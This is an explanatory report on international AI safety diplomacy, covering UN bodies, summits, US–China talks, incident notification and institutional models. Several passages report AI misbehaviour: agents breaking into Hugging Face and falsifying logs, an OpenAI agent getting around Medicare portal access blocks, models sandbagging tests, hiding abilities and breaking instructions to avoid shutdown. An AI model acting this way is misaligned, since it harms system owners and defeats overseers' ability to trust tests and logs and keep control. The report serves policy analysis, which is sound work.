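# Using existing international institutions and neutral venues for talks between states on AI safety

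## What AI safety diplomacy is and where it happens

AI safety diplomacy is work between governments to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The harm can come from misuse (such as building a weapon with a model's help), malfunction, or loss of human control over a system. Governments exchange test results, commission joint scientific reviews and write shared principles. In 2026, two governments began to settle who should call whom after an accident. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

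Nearly all AI safety diplomacy happens in existing institutions and venues. In 2023 the founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed a new body for "superintelligence", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General backed the idea. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the politics too complicated for one body to take on. The paper predicts that governments will build some new institutions but more often adapt old ones. Someone planning talks therefore has to work out which existing institution or venue suits each conversation.

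### Why the problem crosses borders

AI systems built in one country act in others. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with digital tools and little human direction, and in 2026 some agents accessed systems without authorisation. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* describes two cases. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

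Incident notification is an arrangement by which one state promptly warns another of a serious event involving an AI system. The case for it is that misreading such an event could be worse than the event itself. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

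Models also cross borders when some developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed, points out that a developer cannot withdraw such a model and that users can remove its safeguards. One state's safety rules give people in other states little protection from models altered this way. The Panel adds that most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and that poorer countries are less able to limit the damage from misuse.

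### How much of the computing power two countries hold

According to the United Nations' Scientific Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of AI chips that work together) in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. The often-repeated claim that the United States and China hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems is broader than the Panel's statement. It comes from The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026), which added the Panel's figures for the two countries together.

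The Panel's figure covers only known computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, gives the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025, so the Panel's figure probably comes from Epoch's data and neither confirms the other. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The figures are also becoming out of date, because the performance of the leading machines has doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

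In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. It estimated that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Combined with Epoch's median, that would give China about 12%, including smuggled chips. It is therefore safer to put the two countries' combined share at "between 80% and 90%" than at "90%".

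| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Computing power of AI chips by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |

Computing power is only an indirect measure of frontier development, and Epoch AI thinks most of it probably does not go to frontier AI. The last row therefore counts models instead, with percentages calculated from the counts in the Panel's report. By that measure, the two countries together still have 88%, but China has a third of the world total and looks much less like a distant second.

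Neither measure covers everything a government might offer in talks. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the Panel observed that those firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. A state can promise only what it can get them to do through law or influence. Some countries with few models of their own are home to suppliers that frontier developers need. The Panel lists steps in the chip supply chain where one company has 80% or more of the world market, including ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines and TSMC in East Asia for the most advanced chips.

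### Kinds of talks, and the rules they run under

Diplomats sort talks by who attends and in what capacity. Official talks, or track 1, take place between governments. In November 2025, for example, American and Chinese military officers met for three days in Hawaii to discuss safety at sea and in the air, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*. Unofficial talks, or track 2, bring together people who hold no government post. The best-known case is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 gathered scientists from both Cold War blocs to talk about nuclear weapons.

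Semi-official talks, or track 1.5, fall between official and unofficial talks. Officials attend in a private capacity, so they can try out an idea without committing their government. In practice, meetings fit this description only loosely. UA.News' *China and US hold dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026) describes the 2026 China–US Political Dialogue in Beijing, where people from American political parties and business met representatives of Chinese government bodies, think tanks and universities. That mix is typical of track 1.5, but the head of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department spoke much as he would have at an official meeting.

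A mandate is what a body's members have formally authorised it to do. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a mandate that covers parts of internet regulation, and the Carnegie Endowment paper describes increasingly contentious elections for the ITU's leadership. A mandate can also exclude subjects. The General Assembly limited the Scientific Panel to non-military AI, so a state that wants to discuss AI in weapons has to do so elsewhere.

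Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant objects. States don't have to vote for it, so a state with doubts can let it through by staying silent. But a single state can also block a text or prevent talks from starting. In 2009, Pakistan's objection was enough to prevent negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons.

Neutral ground means a host or organiser that the main parties accept as not serving one side. For example, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in 1985 in Geneva, and Switzerland belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact. The organiser can matter as much as the city because whoever sends the invitations usually also drafts the agenda.

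### Legitimacy

States may ignore a body's texts even when it has the right mandate. Legitimacy refers to the grounds on which states accept a body's work, and the usual way of analysing it comes from a long debate about the European Union. In works of 1970 and 1999, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input-oriented and output-oriented arguments for accepting a government's decisions. Input concerns the quality of participation in making a rule, and output concerns how well the rule solves the problem. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that scholars had neglected the process between the two, which she called throughput. She judged it by whether it is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. In talks between states, the three sources of legitimacy are who takes part, how they decide and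 what they deliver.

The United Nations' trade and development body counted 118 countries that have no part in the major discussions on AI governance, according to the UN's Scientific Panel. Most of these countries are in the global South.

A group whose members want different things can seek the widest possible agreement or let the majority prevail (Scharpf 1998). States that are wary of being outvoted tend to insist on broad agreement, which is why consensus rules exist, but this often produces weaker texts. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured, so few venues can currently claim legitimacy based on results.

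Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about citizens and the EU, and the fit with diplomacy is loose. EU citizens elect a parliament, whereas in a UN body a government speaks for its people whether or not they chose it. Two of their ideas still carry over well. Scharpf treats legitimacy as relational, meaning that a body has it in the eyes of someone, so a venue that satisfies France may not satisfy China. Schmidt holds that a change in one source of legitimacy can strengthen or weaken the other two. For example, admitting fifty more states to a meeting improves participation but may well slow decisions.

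### Reach

Reach is how much a venue covers, measured by both the number of states taking part and their share of frontier AI development and computing power.

An agreement can include nearly every state and still leave out most of the computing power. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The United States, which has roughly three quarters of the total computing power, was not a member then. It rejoined in July 2023 but had not adopted the text by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. A meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, by contrast, involves only two states but 80% to 90% of the computing power.

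The second measure should be interpreted carefully, because chips in one country may serve companies from another. Epoch AI's data include a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then operate with several American firms. Counting by location would assign the whole campus to the United Arab Emirates.

### The venues, and the sequence since 2023

States discuss AI safety in several kinds of venue. UN bodies are open to every member state, while other organisations admit only some states. These include the OECD, the G7 and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Technical bodies bring together government testing institutes or the people who write industrial standards. Talks also take place at AI summits, which move from host to host, in unofficial dialogues between experts, and in meetings between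 two governments on the margins of larger gatherings. Carnegie researchers call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the rest. They liked its flexibility, since governments can choose whom to invite for each subject and need not wait for a treaty. They also warned that a state unhappy with one body can turn to another or found a rival. The United Nations' Scientific Panel was more critical of the existing venues, which it called "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggested a UN platform as one promising option for continuous dialogue. A UN panel may be inclined to favour a UN platform, but its criticism that the existing venues lack continuity is fair.

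The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended, and 28 countries agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN convened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, where they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes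 linger*, a fourth meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

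## Deciding what the talks should produce

A convener first has to decide what the talks should produce, because that determines who should attend and where they should meet. Talks on AI safety could realistically produce five things: a shared account of the evidence, common testing methods, incident notification, political commitments, and verified limits on what developers may build or run. A meeting of delegates from 190 countries is a good place to adopt principles, but a poor one to discuss an unfixed security flaw in a particular model.

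### Five products and what each one needs

| Product | Who must be present | Secrecy | Technical skill | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account of the evidence | Scientists from many countries, plus governments if they are to accept the findings | Low | High | Not needed |
| Common testing methods | Government testing institutes and frontier developers | Low for general methods, high for tests on weapons or hacking | Very high | Not needed |
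| Incident notification | States that host frontier developers, states that an incident could hit, and the officials who would take the call | Moderate to high | Moderate | Optional between states, important over companies |
| Political commitments | Ministers or leaders | Low | Low | Not needed |
| Verified limits | The United States and China at least, with their developers | High | Very high | Needed in practice |

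A shared account of the evidence is a report on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, which governments with different interests accept as a starting point. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain why such a report is hard to write. Governments trust findings they helped to draft, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the findings. The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park had an interim version after six months, partly because its chair had full editorial control. Advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and dissent. But the report drew only on published sources, and companies keep much of the newest information about frontier systems private. Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single process could be fast, independent and politically accepted,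 so they proposed two reports: a broad UN report that scientists and member states would write together over several years, and a yearly report on advanced AI led by independent scientists.

Common testing methods let one government interpret another's results. Developing them suits a small group, because testing requires access to a real model, which the developer usually controls. Governments can publish a test for biased answers online, but a test of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

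An agreement to notify other states of AI incidents has to settle in advance which events count, how soon a warning is due and who receives it. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, identifies two precedents that writers on AI had barely considered: the 1986 convention on early notification of a nuclear accident and the World Health Organization's alert for international health emergencies. A simpler arrangement needs no treaty. The Carnegie Endowment paper counts the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, among confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. Legal requirements matter more inside each country, because a government can pass on only what its companies have told it.

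Political commitments are quick to produce, and many already exist. According to the Carnegie Endowment, by early 2024 the G7, the OECD, UNESCO, the G20, China's foreign ministry and the Bletchley summit had all issued principles using much the same adjectives, such as "trustworthy", "transparent" and "safe". Another such text adds little unless it names an action and a date. Non-binding principles can still serve as a basis for law, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did for later treaties.

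Verified limits are restrictions that others can check, such as a cap on the computing power in a training run. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes checks of increasing strength. States may report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or outsiders may review whether a state has adopted the right rules and enforces them. The most intrusive option is to find and inspect large data centres. Agreement gets harder as the checks get stronger, because each state fears that others will cheat undetected and that inspectors will learn its secrets. Negotiators agreed with difficulty on verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

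### Existing bodies or new ones

Ho and colleagues grouped the work that an international body might do into four institutional models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement, though it would have little settled research to draw on.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its standards might lag behind the technology.
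- A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced systems, at the risk of spreading dangerous ones.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make systems safer. It could struggle to get access to models, and it might draw safety staff away from the companies that build them.

Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such bodies would oversee or depend on. None of the eight functions on their list is warning other states of an incident, a gap that the events of 2026 exposed. The Institute for Law and AI's review includes emergency response among its seven models, but it found few proposals for it.

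Ho and colleagues leave open whether existing or new bodies should do this work. An existing body already has members, staff and rules of procedure, so its members can often take up a new subject without negotiating a founding treaty. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, new treaties are impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Existing bodies also have expertise in their own fields. By 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had started work on AI in nuclear safety, and the World Health Organization on AI in health. *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new bodies and warns that people who make such proposals often underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend existing ones. This warning deserves weight because the same paper says that new bodies may suit advanced AI better.

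One argument for creating new bodies is that the mandates of existing ones don't fit the work. In March 2024 the Carnegie researchers could find no existing institution to adapt for assessing the science of AI. The closest candidate, the 29-member Global Partnership on AI, admitted only states that endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which limited its growth. Speed is another problem, since setting international standards tends to take years. Most older organisations also admit only governments as members, although private companies build most frontier systems. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, is an exception because representatives of employers and workers sit beside governments.

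A new body doesn't always need its own treaty. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, in April 2009, during the global financial crisis. It works under a memorandum of understanding, and the Bank for International Settlements houses and funds it. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force's standards spread well beyond the G7 because banks reduce their business with countries on its blacklist. The Carnegie Endowment paper's warning about rival bodies applies here too, since groups such as BRICS could set up their own bodies in the same way.

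An existing body, or an informal new one attached to it, is therefore the better choice for most of the five products. Verified limits are an exception because they would require inspecting data centres. This would be a new power for any international organisation, and states are unlikely to grant it to either an existing agency or a new one without a treaty.

### What the IPCC, ICAO and the IAEA can teach

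Proposals for AI institutions usually borrow from three organisations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published climate research for 195 member governments. Scientists write the full report, and the governments then approve its summary line by line. This makes it hard for governments to disown the findings, but a full cycle takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. Critics have also accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach political compromise.

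AI has no research base like the one behind the IPCC. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, as Ho and colleagues note, whereas much important AI research appears outside peer-reviewed journals and much of the data is proprietary. Governments had also carried out almost two decades of joint scientific assessments before they founded the IPCC, according to the researcher Roberts, cited in *International AI Institutions*. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer may be a better model for AI because it divides the work among three smaller panels. The IPCC's practice of informing policy without prescribing it would also suit an AI body whose members regulate AI in very different ways.

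The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical standards for air transport and has 193 member states. It audits governments and leaves them to oversee airlines. It publishes the results of safety audits but shares the results of security audits only with its members. An airline that breaks the rules can lose its routes, because members are expected to close their airspace to it.

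AI has no equivalent of airspace. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from countries without international certification. That might work for a commercial service, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. AI is also used in every sector, while ICAO covers only aviation. ICAO's practice of auditing national regulators is a more useful model for AI. Trager and others have proposed an international body that would similarly certify each country's oversight of AI, which they argue would expose fewer trade secrets than international inspection of companies.

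The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the most popular comparison but the weakest fit. Its inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons, and the agency reports to the UN Security Council. The system relies on fissile material being scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Advanced chips are the nearest counterpart in AI, but they have many harmless uses, and a trained model can be copied without anything going missing.

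The politics also differ. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that this bargain held because the United States and the Soviet Union, each able to destroy the other, both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. It found no such shared fear between Washington and Beijing over AI in 2024. Incidents with AI agents have since given both governments more reason for concern, though nothing close to the threat of mutual destruction.

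The IAEA also grew slowly. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Two of its less famous activities, the 1986 notification convention and its advisory missions, are easier to copy. In the missions, outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme.

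### What rivals can share at acceptable risk

Several of these products would have American and Chinese specialists working on the same technical problem. In a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

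Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for AI topics with similar properties. They asked whether joint work on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They then judged four areas of work against these risks.

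| Area of joint work | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
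| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols score best because they mostly record what all sides already know. Two of the five products, incident notification and a shared account of the evidence, fall in this safest category because it includes standards for reporting AI incidents and joint reviews of published research. Governments and companies can still bend a standard towards their own interests, and political interference is a greater risk here than in pure research. Experts seem to manage this risk better than diplomats. According to work by von Ingersleben cited in *International AI Institutions*, American and Chinese specialists readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

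Evaluations are riskier because a good test often includes techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use those techniques to improve its own systems. Tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content, or on how to make tests in general more reliable. Shared infrastructure ranges from harmless testing software to a jointly owned computing cluster, which someone could use for other purposes.

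The low rating for verification applies to research on methods, such as ways to prove how much computing power a training run used. It doesn't cover letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, where they could learn about the hardware and its weaknesses. Even in joint research, one side might hide a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing these methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

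These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they didn't compare the benefits of each area. That matters when planning an agenda from the table, since a topic can be safe to share because it contains little the other side needs.

### A worked example: the Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. When the portal blocked some of its requests, it got around the block and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the files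 contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no sign of access to patient records.

It took 83 days for a warning to reach the Australian government:

- **Up to 54 days before the company knew.** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **At least 29 days before the company told anyone in the government.** On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

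Another nine days passed inside the government. Staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September.

Of the five products, incident notification would have helped most. A fixed deadline could have cut most of the 29 days, and a named contact on duty could have cut most of the nine. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he now thought it better to warn people with partial information. The deadline should therefore run from the first credible sign of a breach. A deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when there was nobody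 to give the warning.

An agreement between governments, like the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, would not have been enough, because a company held the information. Either the United States would have had to require OpenAI to report to it, or Australian law would have had to reach a foreign developer. Australia is now pursuing its own rules. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The recommendations don't themselves create a duty or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

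The case also shows why the definition of a reportable incident matters. Services Australia rated the impact as low, so a scheme that covered only serious damage would have missed the breach. The broader Australian recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour", meaning actions that a system's developer or user did not intend. But a broad definition produces many reports. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and a channel between heads of government would need to filter out most of them.

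The other four products would have done less, or would have been much harder to get:

- **Common testing methods** might have revealed beforehand that the agent tended to work around access blocks. The tests would have had to cover internal models, since a programme limited to public releases would have missed this one.
- **A political commitment** to prompt warnings would probably have changed little without a deadline, because OpenAI could have gone on checking the facts and still called its warning prompt.
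- **A shared account of the evidence** would not have brought the warning forward, though it could help other governments to learn from the case.
- **A verified limit**, such as a ban on running agents without safeguards on the open internet, could have prevented the breach altogether. But someone outside OpenAI would have had to check its internal runs, and the volume is enormous. The company says that its own review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

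## The United Nations: scientific panel, Global Dialogue and Security Council

The UN can bring together the scientists and governments needed to produce a shared account of the evidence. In September 2024 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Governments then took eleven months to agree on how the two would work. The terms they set in the four-page resolution 79/325 explain much of what the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue have and have not done on AI safety.

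### How resolution 79/325 set up the Panel and the Dialogue

The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out these steps:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call for experts. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must go on doing so after their appointment.
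2. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions and of men and women. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only has to consider them.
3. The General Assembly appoints the 40 for three years. They serve in a personal capacity.
4. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
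5. The Panel writes one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where it sees a need, and presents the report at the Global Dialogue.
6. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI governance there for up to two days. The Dialogue has its own two co-chairs, appointed by the President of the General Assembly, who write a summary.

The Assembly gave the Panel a narrow task. The experts assess existing research and don't test models themselves, and the resolution doesn't oblige companies to give them data. Their report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can report that a safeguard often fails but can't tell governments to require a better one. The Panel has no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to find staff within existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.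 A company could therefore help pay for an assessment of its own products, and the main protection against this is that contributions must be public.

The Dialogue covers more topics. The Assembly gave it seven themes, from safe systems to open-source software, and the general aims of supporting the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. The formal product of its first session was the co-chairs' summary, which governments did not negotiate or adopt. States cannot block a summary of this kind, but they have not agreed to its contents either.

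The second session can go further because its co-chairs will hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, although the experts' terms run until February 2029.

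### The vote on the experts and the American objection

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats. The Inquirer reported that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them. The final list included two Americans and two Chinese, the most the rules allowed.

The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted for the list. Paraguay and the United States voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members took no part.

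The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Inquirer, she also criticised the selection as opaque and refused to hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. However, the Panel can only describe the evidence and has no authority over AI.

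The United States could have objected earlier, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. It did not do the same with the AI resolution, so its position seems to have hardened in the following six months.

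Some governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it thought the expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest. The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States opposed the Panel, while China asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and institutions, as a "core issue".

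The American vote did not stop the Panel or remove its two American members. The main practical harm is probably reduced access to information, because most frontier developers are American and the Panel depends on what they and their government choose to share.

### What the Panel reported about safety

The United Nations' Scientific Panel published its preliminary report less than five months after its members were appointed, and its first full report is due in 2027. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weaker methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

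Much of the safety discussion concerns testing. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers decide to share. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Because models can deceive, one might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, either on its own or because someone instructed it to. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The Panel describes several responses, including more realistic tests, monitoring after release, and methods for examining a model's internal workings. Outsiders can use some of these methods only if developers give them much deeper access to closed models.

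On loss of control, the Panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It thinks the risk grows as people give agents more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically help. The Panel would rather assign people to uncertain or ethically difficult decisions, and to work that nobody can yet check automatically.

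The Panel's most concrete findings concern cybersecurity. In tests, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it began using advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can use the same ability. However, these examples come largely from Anthropic and Mozilla, so the Panel had to rely on the kind of company evidence that it criticises elsewhere.

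There is less evidence on biological and chemical weapons. The Panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but it considers the size of the risk and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic "poorly understood". It also knows little about how groups of AI agents interact. Two weeks after the report came out, hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Panel describes a general "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time it is clear.

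The report does not list the points on which Panel members disagreed, although the Panel describes its mandate as recording both consensus and disagreement. The members declared "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, and none of them had to endorse every point. The report presents disagreement better on economics, where it gives competing forecasts. One estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others put the gain in total output at 5% to 7%. The report gives no comparable range of views on loss of control, so a government can't tell whether nearly all 40 experts share the warning or only a majority.

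The report also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which it cites for several findings on risk. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Agreement between the two reports should therefore not count as independent confirmation. The Panel adds authors appointed by the General Assembly from countries as different as Iran, Israel, Senegal and Singapore.

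In public, the co-chairs went further than the report. In a United Nations (2026) press release, the other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks "to our species" were too high. In the same release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, spoke of displaced workers, inequality and dependence on foreign systems. The briefs that the Panel may write next are closer to Gill's concerns. The topics it has named include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not loss of control or dangerous capabilities. The list is open, though, and the Panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set, so a government can ask for a brief on frontier AI safety.

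### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including more than 60 ministers. Over 3,000 participants and more than 1,000 organisations took part, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Other counts differ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The 163 figure is the safest because the UN also uses it.

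The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them will take investment and cooperation.
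- Governments and others must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children from harm.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to cooperate.

Frontier AI safety had a place in the Dialogue, but it became less visible at each stage.

| Stage | Items | Items on safety |
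|---|---|---|
| Themes in resolution 79/325 | 7 | 2: safe, secure and trustworthy systems; transparency, accountability and human oversight |
| Thematic discussions in Geneva | 4 | 1, shared with the compatibility of national rules |
| Areas of convergence | 4 | None as its main subject; one mentions risks in general, another harm to children |

In the United Nations' published programme, the organisers placed human oversight under human rights and paired safe systems with "interoperability", which means making different countries' rules and tests work together. The session on safe systems and interoperability lasted nearly three hours on the second morning. Its opening speakers spent much of their time on interoperability, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript.

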